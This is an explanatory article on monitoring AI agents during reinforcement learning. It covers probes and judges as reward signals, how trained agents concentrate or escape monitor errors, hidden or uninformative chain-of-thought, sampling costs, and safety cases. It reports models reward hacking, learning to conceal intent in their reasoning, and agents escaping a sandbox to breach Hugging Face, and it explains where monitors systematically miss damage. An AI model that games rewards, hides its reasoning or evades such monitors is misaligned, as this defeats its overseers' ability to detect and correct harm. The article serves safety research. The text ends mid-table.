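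Group-relative training probably explains this. Suppose one of sixteen attempts is a hack and three are correct. When the trainer divides by the standard deviation, the hack gets an advantage of about 1.7. If eight attempts are correct, the hack's advantage falls to about 0.9, and the trainer reinforces each of the eight honest solutions just as strongly. Easier problems also raise s, so a less accurate monitor can satisfy the incentive condition.

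The researchers applied these lessons to the other two environments. They made the monitors more sensitive and replaced some of the hardest tasks with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge or, when the monitor was a probe, screening instead of a penalty. The table shows how much less these models hacked than models trained without a monitor.

| Environment | Monitor | Reduction in hacking, in percentage points |
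|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | Probe | 22.4 |
| Medical conversations | Judge | 23.2 |
| Biographies | Probe | 9 |
| Biographies | Judge | 86.2 |

In the medical conversations, both monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of accuracy. The improved judge also eliminated hacking in the biographies, where the original judge had not reduced it at all. A reference text supported 32 percent of claims with the improved judge, 11 percent without a monitor, and 49 percent when the reward had no loophole, so the judge was a partial substitute for a better reward.

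The probe for invented facts caught 68 percent of the examples in its own dataset but only about 30 percent of the hacks that emerged during training. None of the design changes fixed that, and the easier tasks and screening made the probe's results slightly worse.

Wong and colleagues claimed in the abstract of an earlier version that the improved designs cut hacking across runs from 70–100 percent to zero. In the later version, they claim only that some of the interventions returned hacking to its level before training. This narrower claim fits the biography results better. The researchers also chose the monitors' thresholds partly using examples from the environments themselves, which a developer facing an unknown hack wouldn't have.

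They acknowledge that they studied only one small model and only loopholes that a program can verify exactly. Larger models might find more sophisticated ways around a monitor, while better training data might produce monitors that stay effective longer. They conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance, and that monitoring can't replace careful task design.

### Concentration and escape

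Undetected damage can rise or fall while the rate of detected damage falls. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rollouts delete a dataset and the monitor misses 5 of them. After training, only 10 in 1,000 do, and the monitor misses 4. Slightly fewer deletions go undetected, even though the monitor's miss rate has risen from 10 to 40 percent. If 12 rollouts had deleted a dataset and the monitor had missed 9, total damage would still have fallen by about three quarters, but undetected damage would have almost doubled.

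*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) calls the first outcome concentration and the second escape. The researchers trained two chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to handle harmful requests, using GRPO and the verdicts of Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. They focused on confident misses, which are harmful responses that Jev rated safe with at least 93 percent confidence. Systems that send only uncertain cases to a stronger judge would never check these.

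They tracked two figures, using another model, Qwen3Guard, to decide which responses were really harmful:

share = confident misses / harmful responses

amount = confident misses / all responses to harmful requests

The amount equals the rate of harmful responses multiplied by the share, so it can fall while the share rises. The researchers compared the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299. The table shows four of the runs on Llama-3.1-8B. In two of them, the reward was the probability that the response was safe. In the other two, it was 1 if Jev rated the response more likely safe than harmful, and 0 otherwise.

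| Reward | Harmful responses | Share missed | Amount missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14% → 18% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Probability | 13.9% → 4.0% | 13% → 32% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| 0 or 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14% → 24% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| 0 or 1 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10% → 30% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

The amount fell in all 11 runs that used the probability, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. The share rose in most of these runs, so the pattern was concentration. Both runs with the 0-or-1 reward showed escape. In the last row, the model gave a third fewer harmful responses, but confident misses nearly doubled. The two models trained with the 0-or-1 reward also complied less often than the original model on HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, so a developer relying on that test would have seen only an improvement.

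One reason may be that a reward based on the probability rises when a response becomes a little safer, whereas a 0-or-1 reward is the same for every response on the safe side of the threshold. The 0-or-1 reward also gave all eight responses the same score in 92 percent of groups, compared with 70 to 75 percent for the probability. The model learns nothing from a group whose scores are all the same.

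Graded scores are not always safer. In the programming environment, the proportional penalty most often made the model stop solving problems. The settings differ, since Lee and colleagues used the judge's score as the whole reward for harmful requests, while Wong and colleagues subtracted it from a reward for solving a problem. Lee and colleagues also tested the 0-or-1 version of Jev's verdict on only one model.

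The choice of reference model matters too. In two runs where WildGuard, an openly available classifier, supplied the reward, the amount of missed harm showed no clear change when measured with Qwen3Guard. When measured with gpt-oss-120b, it rose in both runs, significantly in one, from 0.95 to 2.01 percent. A developer using only Qwen3Guard as a reference would have missed the possible escape.

Two human annotators reviewed 60 late responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged. The final label was harmful for only 13.3 percent of them, and the annotators often disagreed. The review covered two probability runs and no 0-or-1 runs, so the escape finding depends on the verdicts of other models. The direction of change is probably more reliable than the absolute amounts.

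A second judge caught few of Jev's confirmed misses. In the whole human review, Jev had confidently passed 10 responses that people labelled harmful. The cheaper backup model caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. On a separate set of human-labelled responses, two other safety classifiers each missed about half of Jev's 30 confident misses. If the errors had been independent, the overlap would have been about three.

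### When the monitor looks for side effects

Agents usually gain less from side effects than from reward hacks, so a weaker monitor can discourage side effects. In one version of the full-disk example, deleting the dataset raises the chance of a passing build by 30 percentage points. In the other, it makes no difference. If the penalty equals the reward for a passing build, d − f has to exceed 0.3 in the first version and 0 in the second. A monitor with random errors and 70 percent accuracy would be good enough to discourage the deletion in both versions, although it is too weak to make honesty the better-rewarded choice in the programming environment.

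Systematic errors can still encourage damage that gains the agent nothing. Suppose the monitor never catches one method of deletion but wrongly flags 5 percent of clean rollouts at random. With a penalty of 0.4, clean work loses 0.02 points on average and the undetected deletion loses none, so training slightly favours the deletion. Without false flags, both would earn the same reward. Reducing false flags therefore weakens the incentive to cause undetected damage, even if the monitor catches no more deletions.

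Monitors for side effects are likely to make systematic errors, because some kinds of damage leave no trace in the evidence they receive. For example, a judge that reads only the log will always miss changes the log doesn't show. The programming hack was also very rare before training, whereas agents already cause some side effects without being trained to. Some of an agent's successful rollouts would probably contain undetected damage from the start, so the agent wouldn't have to discover it during training.

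These are predictions from the reward formula, and neither Wong and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested them. Their models wrote single responses and used no tools. In a long rollout, an agent has many more ways to reach the same result, so it could be more likely to find one the monitor misses. But a penalty on one action might also teach it more precisely what to avoid.

RLVP's experiment with shell commands comes closer, but its violation count couldn't show whether the agents had switched to damage that the rules didn't cover.

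## Training on a monitor or keeping it as an independent check

The probes and judges that Wong and colleagues used became less accurate as models trained against them. A developer with one good monitor therefore has to choose between using it to train the agent and keeping it as an independent check. Including its verdict in the reward can change what the agent does, but it makes a later clean report weaker evidence, because training has rewarded the agent for getting clean reports.

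### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the agent with the full disk still deletes other people's datasets. Call an agent that does so careless, and one that doesn't careful. By Bayes' rule,

odds of careless after a clean report = odds before × P(clean report | careless) / P(clean report | careful)

The table gives three invented cases. In the first, the monitor was not used in training. In the other two, its verdict was part of the reward, which reduced the number of careless agents but taught most of those that remained to avoid being flagged.

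| Monitor | Careless before the check | Careless agents that pass | Careful agents that pass | Careless after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held out | 30% | 10% | 90% | 4.5% |
| In the reward, some improvement | 10% | 80% | 99% | 8.2% |
| In the reward, large improvement | 5% | 80% | 99% | 4.1% |

When the monitor is part of the reward, a clean report from it barely changes the estimate. If training improved the agent's behavior enough, the agent may still be safer than one that passed a held-out check, as in the last row. But the developer would have trouble telling the last two rows apart, because the agent trained against the monitor that could have distinguished them.

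A held-out monitor is only useful if the developer can act on a bad report. In the first row, 34 percent of agents fail the check. The developer could discard a failed agent and train another, and if the attempts were independent, the 4.5 percent would still apply to the first agent that passed. But agents trained by the same team with similar methods probably share many faults, so each failure is a reason to be more suspicious of the next agent. If the developer keeps adjusting the training until an agent passes, the check also gradually becomes a training signal, though a much weaker one than a penalty on every rollout.

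### The reasoning as evidence

Most of the debate about this dilemma concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. This text can contain evidence that the agent's commands don't. An agent might write that a folder looks like somebody's research data, then delete it with the same command it would use on a cache. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI reported that penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating reduced the cheating somewhat but taught the model to hide its intent.

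Grading the reasoning doesn't always have this effect. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) cite earlier work from 2026 that attributes the damage to a conflict between the reward for the reasoning and the reward for the output. Suppose deleting the dataset helps the build pass, and a judge penalizes any reasoning that mentions the deletion. The agent then can't earn both rewards while honestly describing what it is doing. A reward for writing the reasoning in capital letters creates no such conflict, because the agent can describe the deletion in capitals. A reward for correctly working out who owns each folder might make the reasoning more informative, since the agent has to do that work to score well.

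In experiments with language models, conflicting rewards made the reasoning much less useful to a monitor, while the other kinds left it readable. The conflicting rewards were also harder to optimize, which may explain why some earlier attempts to provoke hidden reasoning failed. If the same holds for side effects, penalizing reasoning about a deletion should be less risky when the agent gains nothing from the deletion, because it can stop deleting.

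### Reasoning graded by accident

OpenAI's current guidelines for reinforcement learning, from September 2026, include a rule that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

An ordinary software mistake can break such a rule. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some graders had been able to read the reasoning of models in training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. It found this by running a new automatic detector on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the rollouts.

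OpenAI concluded that accidentally grading its models' chains of thought during RL probably hadn't made the models much harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examines the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood saw a draft of OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI added information in response to Redwood's questions.

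Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders that couldn't see it agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. OpenAI's monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can detect misbehavior from the reasoning, also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

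Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI and said the evidence removed about 80 percent of the added concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The remaining doubt is about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. Two graders with different prompts might disagree 3 percent of the time, which would hide a 1 percent effect of seeing the reasoning.

In one of Redwood's scenarios, a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1 percent of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. The model could learn to stop mentioning these goals without any change in its monitorability score. At GPT-5.4 Thinking's rate of exposure, this would involve only 15 rollouts in a million. (Redwood gives a figure ten times as high, apparently through an arithmetic slip.)

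Such weak pressure could still matter in a very large training run. Redwood assumes that its effect is roughly proportional to its strength. If the standard deviation of the reasoning's effect on the reward is one ten-thousandth of the reward's total standard deviation, training on 10 million rollouts would change the reasoning about as much as training on 1,000 rollouts whose rewards varied only because of the reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published the size of its runs, but Redwood thinks they may be large enough that even this equivalent amount of training exceeds the amount used in almost all research on the subject.

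OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately graded the reasoning. All but one graded more samples than had been graded in training any of the affected released models, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. Rare admissions of bad intentions might be more sensitive to grading, though, and Redwood estimated about a 3 percent chance that the models had learned to suppress them or other concerning statements.

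Even then, a model would probably reveal a damaging action while planning it. A monitor could catch an agent that was about to delete a dataset, but the developer might never see the agent write that other people's files don't matter. The loss would limit what the developer can learn about the agent's inclinations more than it would limit the monitor's ability to stop a particular action.

Redwood's favorable conclusion depends partly on trusting OpenAI. Redwood said the disclosure would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had selected the evidence to reassure people. According to Redwood, Anthropic made the same mistake as OpenAI, exposing the reasoning of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to graders in 8 percent of training episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that Anthropic's risk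 report relied little on readable reasoning, so preserving it had not been a top priority.

### When nobody grades the reasoning

Keeping every grader away from the reasoning doesn't ensure that it stays informative. Yan and Hewitt trained three open models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions, without ever grading the reasoning:

- The prompt set a word limit, but the model earned a reward only by exceeding it.
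- The model had to compare a Gemini response with a Claude response that people liked equally, and earned the most by strongly preferring Gemini.
- The model had to write a correct program, but earned a reward only if the program passed some of its tests and failed others.

Control models received rewards that matched the instructions. A judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the instructions and reasoning, but not the final output, and predicted whether the model was pursuing another goal. On average, models trained on the flawed rewards hacked in 87 percent of responses, compared with 5 percent for the controls. The judge flagged only 18 percent of the hacks.

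The reasoning mostly discussed the instructions. In the first task, models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote responses that were sometimes three times that length. In some programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger judge helped only when the reasoning contained evidence of the problem, such as a draft of the faulty program. A stronger judge made no difference in the comparison task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

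The conflict between rewards can't explain these results, because nothing rewarded the reasoning. That explanation mainly applies when the model needs its reasoning to earn the outcome reward, and a model can exceed a word limit without planning it in its reasoning. An agent that has to find a dataset, work out its size and get around a permission restriction would probably need to write down more of its plan. The results may therefore understate how informative an agent's reasoning would be on a long task.

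Each hack was also visible in the output. For instance, counting words would catch every violation of the word limit. The study therefore shows that a model's reasoning can become poor evidence even when its output is still good evidence. Two of the three models became harder to monitor even when the limit was removed from the prompt so that the reward no longer contradicted an explicit instruction. The third became easier to monitor because its reasoning listed many topics to cover, which suggested a long response.

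### Training a model to state its reward

Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to find out what the reward favors and train the model to state it:

1. During a first training run, save responses to 50 separate prompts every ten steps, along with their rewards.
2. Give a language model the responses to the five prompts whose rewards varied most, and ask for eight possible descriptions of what the reward favors.
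3. Add each description to the prompt of the original, untrained model, and keep the one that raises its reward most.
4. Train the original model again, adding the description to the prompt for half the responses in each group. The update treats every response as if the prompt had contained no description, so the model learns to bring it up unprompted.

Only half the prompts include the description. If all of them did, almost every response would mention the reward, whether the response scored well or badly, so training would not favor mentioning it.

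The table shows the results, averaged over the three models. The monitorability score is the share of responses from models with the flawed reward that the judge flags, multiplied by the share of control responses it doesn't flag. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags half the responses at random scores 0.25.

| Task | Hack rate before the remedy | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
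| Word limit | 100% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Comparing responses | 98% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Programming | 62% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

The judge flagged 85 percent of the hacks after the remedy, compared with 18 percent before. But the models still hacked in 79 percent of responses, and the main change was that their responses now disclosed it. The method also caused false flags. In the comparison task, the correct reward favored a tie regardless of response quality. A control model that stated this sounded as though it were ignoring its instructions, and the judge often flagged it.

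The descriptions may be more useful than the second training run. According to one, the reward favored the response written by Gemini, whatever its quality. A developer who reads that can correct the reward instead of training another model to exploit it openly. Teaching the model to state its reward makes more sense when nobody knows how to correct the reward. Even then, the model learns the statement in training, so its reasoning may contain the same errors or omissions as the description.

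### Other pressures on the reasoning

Grading the output can also change the reasoning because the same model writes both. For example, if a judge penalizes final messages that mention a deletion, the model may become less likely to mention deletions in its reasoning too. Yan and Hewitt attribute this concern to Drori and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought*. Redwood considers it very plausible that this spillover affects monitorability more than the small amount of accidental grading did. It is also concerned that training new models on the outputs of older ones could pass on uninformative reasoning.

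An ordinary part of the training algorithm may also make a model's reasoning a less accurate account of what it does, even if the developer never grades that reasoning. Many trainers add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting too far from the word probabilities of an earlier version. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about flaws in a programming environment and asked them not to exploit the flaws, but the models learned to do so anyway. The model's reasoning matched its actions in a run without the KL penalty, but not in a run with it. Two runs are weak evidence, but a plausible explanation is that the earlier version rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty discouraged the model from writing about it.

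### Keeping some evidence out of the reward

A developer can base the reward only on the agent's actions and the state of the system, and use the agent's reasoning only for checks. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend a similar approach, in which developers adjust graders to penalize attempts to exploit a test but don't show them the reasoning. The drawback is that the monitor used for the reward is weaker. In OpenAI's 2025 experiments, a monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions caught many reward hacks that an actions-only monitor missed, and hardly ever missed one that the actions-only monitor caught.

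The loss is probably smaller for accidental side effects, because neither the agent's reasoning nor the activations a probe reads can reveal a danger the agent doesn't know about. Excluding the reasoning from the reward offers only partial protection because of spillover.

Another option is to use one monitor for the reward and another for the audit. A second judge with the same evidence may offer little independence, since Wong and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy carried over to judges they hadn't used in training. Different evidence should help more. For example, the reward could come from a judge that reads the commands, while the audit compares snapshots. Setia and colleagues' judges made noticeably different mistakes when one read the record and the other inspected the system, but no agent had trained against either judge, and nobody has yet shown that the difference would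 survive training.

To keep an independent check, the developer has to run a second monitor and leave some of the best evidence out of the reward. If the snapshots reveal deletions that the reward judge misses, the developer may want to penalize those too. Doing so could reduce the deletions but would require a new audit.

A monitor can also alert people to problems during training. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI's system combines probes, judges that review conversations and tool use, and agents that investigate transcripts and system records. In September 2026, the system flagged a model's unauthorized internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the incident three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning to strengthen its safeguards. A monitor can therefore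 be useful without a penalty for each flag, though one detected incident doesn't show how many the system misses.

### Repairing the task

After a monitor flags a behavior, the developer can also fix the flaw that let the behavior earn reward. In OpenAI's 2025 experiments, an agent discovered two hacks that worked in nearly all its training environments. Staff patched the underlying bugs each time, and the hacking rate fell sharply.

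Repairing a flaw removes the gain from every hack that uses it, so the agent can't benefit by describing the hack differently. A penalty still lets the agent gain from hacks that go undetected. With a repair, the monitor only has to detect the flaw once, and its output never enters the reward.

Side effects often need a different kind of repair. When deleting the dataset doesn't affect the build, the deletion earns no extra reward that the developer could remove. The developer could instead make the outcome test fail if the dataset is missing, or take away the agent's permission to delete it. Changing the test adds a rule checker to the reward, but the developer can still use the judge that found the problem as an independent check.

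Repairs also take staff time, and they suit a bug shared by thousands of environments better than a stray deletion in one. Flaws that the monitor doesn't detect go unrepaired, so over many rounds the remaining hacks will tend to be ones it misses. OpenAI's two patches are encouraging, but OpenAI didn't compare them with penalizing the same hacks.

### Monitors in a safety case

Developers face this dilemma when they have to justify continuing a training run or releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's September guidelines describe safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases by November and was measuring monitorability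 during training and before deployment.

A safety case that relies on clean reports from monitors should state whether each monitor's verdicts influenced training, including indirectly through repairs or repeated attempts. If a monitor reads the agent's reasoning, the safety case also needs evidence that the reasoning still predicts what the agent does. Showing that the reasoning was never graded wouldn't be enough, as Yan and Hewitt's models show.

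Outside assessors may be able to check some of this. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six working inside the company for four months. The team will examine whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behavior. Apollo will have access to records of training interventions, which should help it determine what the models trained against. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence from its published reports, though Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

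## What monitoring costs

A developer who trains on one monitor and keeps another as an independent check has to pay for both. Rewarding only outcomes avoids most of that expense, but any damaging habits the agent keeps will eventually cause harm. That harm is hard to compare with the expense of monitoring because it comes later and often affects people other than the developer.

### The costs of a training run

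A rule checker uses almost no computing power, but a judge has to run a neural network over the whole rollout. If the judge is as large as the agent, reading a rollout takes about as many calculations as writing it did, although the judge finishes sooner because it can process many tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Updating the agent on the rollout takes about three times as many calculations as writing it, so a judge of this size that reads each rollout once and writes a short verdict adds about a quarter to the total. If the judge rereads everything so far after each of 200 steps, it processes about a hundred times as much text, unless it can save and reuse its earlier calculations.

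Snapshots take up storage. In the full-disk example, the cache and the dataset together hold 50 gigabytes, so copying them before and after each of 10,000 rollouts would take a petabyte. A system can use far less by saving the starting state once, since all attempts at a task share it, and then saving only what each attempt changed. It could also save only a list of files with a short fingerprint of each one's contents, which would show that the dataset had disappeared but not what was in it.

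Human review is slow. The monitor in the earlier base-rate example raised 585 flags per 10,000 rollouts, of which 90 were correct. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per flag, checking them all takes 97.5 hours, or 65 minutes for each damaging rollout found. OpenAI argued in 2025 that checking agents' actions by hand almost certainly wouldn't scale, since people can't practically review 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer.

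Monitoring also causes delay. The trainer can't calculate a group's advantages until it has every verdict, though the judge can start on finished rollouts while others are still running. The delay is worse if the harness waits for approval before each command. At three seconds per check, a rollout with 200 commands takes ten minutes longer.

False flags waste some of what the agent could have learned. In the base-rate example, dropping every flagged rollout removes 90 damaging ones but also discards 495 clean ones, along with the computation that produced them. Penalizing clean rollouts is worse than discarding them. Suppose all sixteen agents in a group pass the build without causing damage, and the monitor wrongly flags one. With a penalty of 0.4, that rollout has an advantage of −0.375, so training discourages acceptable work.

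### OpenAI's 20 percent estimate

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives the best public estimate of how much compute monitoring uses. It puts the amount at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, and says this "varies substantially" between workloads. Inference means running a model to produce output, so the percentage doesn't apply to the computation that updates the model's weights. If inference accounts for half the compute in a training run, monitoring it adds about 10 percent to the run's total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites a spokesperson as saying the figure reflects internal research.

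The system saves money by working in stages. Probes check the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computation at each stage. OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Suppose a probe costs 1 percent as much as the rollout it checks, and a judge costs as much as the rollout. Judging every rollout would add 100 percent to the cost of inference. If the probe checks every rollout and sends a tenth of them to the judge, the two together add only 11 percent. But the judge never reads the rollouts the probe misses, so if the probe catches 95 percent of damaging rollouts and the judge recognises 90 percent of those, the system detects 85.5 percent.

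OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a version with four layers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that the next layer, a reviewer based on a language model, receives the activity the probes flag and a random 5 percent of the rest. The random sample catches at most one in twenty of the cases the probes miss, but it lets OpenAI estimate how many there are. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use probes to decide what a language model should examine, according to *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), though their systems look for misuse by people.

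Frontier reinforcement-learning runs skip the probes, which are the cheap first layer of monitoring. Their activity goes straight to the reviewer, which checks it at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarizes its earlier work to free up context. Monitoring these runs may well cost more than the August average as a result.

OpenAI describes the system as a safeguard rather than a source of reward, and its August post covers monitoring separately from its work on improving reward models. According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI tracks flags during reinforcement learning to guide its investigations and decide whether to continue or change a run. The 20 percent estimate is therefore only a rough guide to the cost of monitor-based reward. Unlike a safeguard, which has to raise an alarm while the agent is still working, a reward can be computed after the rollout ends. But it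 also has to account for minor damage, such as an extra calendar entry, that would never justify alerting a security team.

### Judges inside training runs

Figures for judges that supply a reward are harder to find. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, trained an agent with 8 billion parameters to search the web, run code and read files. A judge built from the same base model read each rollout, critiqued it and scored it between 0 and 1. The trainer added 0.3 times the score to a reward for the correct answer.

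Making the judge also took a lot of compute. Gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, wrote the 118,000 assessments used to train it. The agent and the judge each trained on eight A800 GPUs, but the paper's main text doesn't give the judge's share of the compute. By the rough calculation above, a judge the same size as the agent would add at least a quarter to the compute needed for the agent's reinforcement learning, since this judge also writes out its reasoning.

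Adding the judge's score improved results on 11 of 12 benchmarks, including a rise from 32 to 41 percent on xbench, a test of search agents. Performance levelled off when the score's weight was between 0.2 and 0.4, and fell slightly at 0.5. This judge assessed the quality of the agent's reasoning and tool use, which helps the agent find correct answers. A judge that checks only for side effects is less likely to justify its cost through better performance, because avoiding damage often doesn't improve the result.

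### Checking only some of the rollouts

An obvious way to save money is to send the judge a random share q of the rollouts. If the judge never flags clean work, the incentive condition becomes

qdλ > g

where d is the detection rate, λ the penalty and g the agent's gain from causing damage, as before. This is why checking a tenth of the rollouts requires a penalty ten times as large.

The average penalty can stay the same, but it becomes much less predictable. A damaging rollout loses λ with probability qd and otherwise loses nothing. At the break-even penalty, λ = g/(qd), the variance of this loss is

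λ² · qd(1 − qd) = g²(1 − qd)/(qd)

The table uses a detection rate of 90 percent and g = 0.3, the gain from deleting the dataset in the full-disk example.

| Share of rollouts checked | Break-even penalty | Variance of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 3.33 | 0.91 |

For comparison, an agent that deletes the dataset passes the build 80 percent of the time, so its outcome reward has a variance of 0.16. The penalty adds little to this with full checking, but accounts for most of the reward's variance with 10 percent checking. The agent then learns more slowly because which rollouts get reinforced often depends on chance.

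This can cancel the savings. If flags are independent of whether the build passes, the variance of a damaging rollout's total reward rises from 0.17 to 1.07, so the trainer needs about 6.3 times as many damaging rollouts to estimate their average reward equally well. The judge reads 63 percent as many rollouts as before, but the agent has to produce 6.3 times as many. On these assumptions, checking a tenth of the rollouts is cheaper only if judging a rollout costs more than about 14 times as much as producing it.

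False flags make a large penalty even riskier, because a clean success that loses 3.33 points scores far below an ordinary failure. Sampling is much better suited to an audit, where the developer wants to know how common damage is and doesn't have to scale up a penalty to compensate for the unchecked rollouts.

### When a reward goes unseen

When only a sample of rollouts is checked, the trainer must also decide what to assume about the rest. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) studies a general form of this problem. A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It normally assumes that the agent observes every reward. In the monitored version, a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent observes the reward for an action. The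 monitor has its own states, actions and rewards, and a negative monitor reward can represent the cost of checking.

At step t, let r_t^e be the reward from the environment and r_t^m the reward from the monitor. The agent's goal is to maximize the expected value of

Σ_t γ^(t−1) · (r_t^e + r_t^m)

where γ discounts later rewards. The agent may receive ⊥, meaning "unobservable", instead of r_t^e, but the true reward still counts. Parisi and colleagues give the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. The owner's silence doesn't make the spill acceptable.

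One experiment tested several ways of handling unseen rewards on a grid of nine cells. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 10 for stepping on certain cells. It could ask to see its reward, at a penalty of 0.2 points per step. Once the agent knows the grid, its best policy is to avoid the penalized cells and never ask.

| How the agent treats an unseen reward | What it learned |
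|---|---|
| As zero | Cross the bad cells unmonitored, and ask only when about to earn a positive reward |
| Skips the update | Avoid the bad cells, but pay for monitoring at every step |
| As the average reward it has seen for that action in that cell | Avoid the bad cells and never ask |

In a harder version, the agent had to press a button to switch monitoring on or off. An agent that skipped updates moved at random whenever monitoring was off, because it had learned nothing about those situations. Filling in the average also worked in this version.

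Parisi and colleagues prove that this method finds the best policy if three conditions hold. The agent must be able to keep returning to every state, it must sometimes see the reward for each action in each state, and any reward it sees must be the true one. The agent still took longer to learn than one that saw every reward, up to twice as long when the rewards were noisy.

When a language model is the agent, the trainer usually decides which rollouts to check. If the trainer chooses at random, counting unchecked rollouts as clean can work, because a larger penalty weight λ makes up for the missing penalties. This fails if the agent can influence which rollouts are checked. For example, if the judge gives no verdict on rollouts too long for it to read, and the trainer counts them as clean, the agent can avoid the penalty by making damaging rollouts longer.

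A trainer can instead estimate the missing verdicts with a cheap monitor, such as a probe, and use the judge to correct it:

penalty = λ · [m + (c/q)(j − m)]

Here m is 1 if the cheap monitor would flag the rollout, j is 1 if the judge would flag it, and c is 1 if the judge checks it. Each is 0 otherwise. When c is 0, the trainer doesn't need j. Averaged over the random checks, the penalty equals λj, the same as if the judge had read every rollout. If the cheap monitor and the judge agree on 90 percent of damaging rollouts, checking a tenth of them gives a variance of about 0.11 in the earlier example, instead of 0.91. If the agent learns to get past the cheap monitor, the average stays correct but the variance rises again.

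No estimate can account for damage that the judge never detects. Such damage violates the requirement that the agent sometimes see the true reward for every action. The judge's mistakes violate a second requirement, that any reward the agent sees be the true one.

### Costs that arrive later

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a restricted environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behavior were not running during those evaluations. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, later investigated. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 on access to the models that helped it read them. That is about $300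 per transcript, excluding the cost of people's time.

The response also slowed OpenAI's research. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research environments and expanded monitoring. It said meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI later replayed the incident with its improved monitors running. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems, The Tribune reports. This suggests that monitoring could have prevented most of the damage, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. Early detection can still disrupt training. When the monitors caught an agent reaching the internet in September, OpenAI paused training of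 its most advanced models for 11 days.

The Hugging Face breach shows the harm that can result from leaving agents unmonitored, but it isn't evidence that outcome-only reward caused the behavior. Comparing outcome-only reward with monitor-based reward requires assumptions. If monitoring adds 20 percent to a run's inference compute and a serious problem would force the developer to repeat the whole run, monitoring saves inference compute when it prevents a repeat in more than one run in five. This calculation leaves out the harm to users, which may matter more.

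Suppose monitor-based reward adds $200,000 to the cost of training and lowers the rate of harmful deletions from 10 to 2 per 100,000 tasks. If each deletion costs $50 to repair, the savings cover the added cost after 50 million tasks. If each costs $5,000, they cover it after 500,000 tasks. But the developer pays for the monitoring, while the people whose data is deleted bear most of the damage, so a developer that counts only its own costs will tend to spend too little on monitoring.

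### Where each monitor is worth its price

| Monitor | Main cost | Effect of a longer rollout |
|---|---|---|
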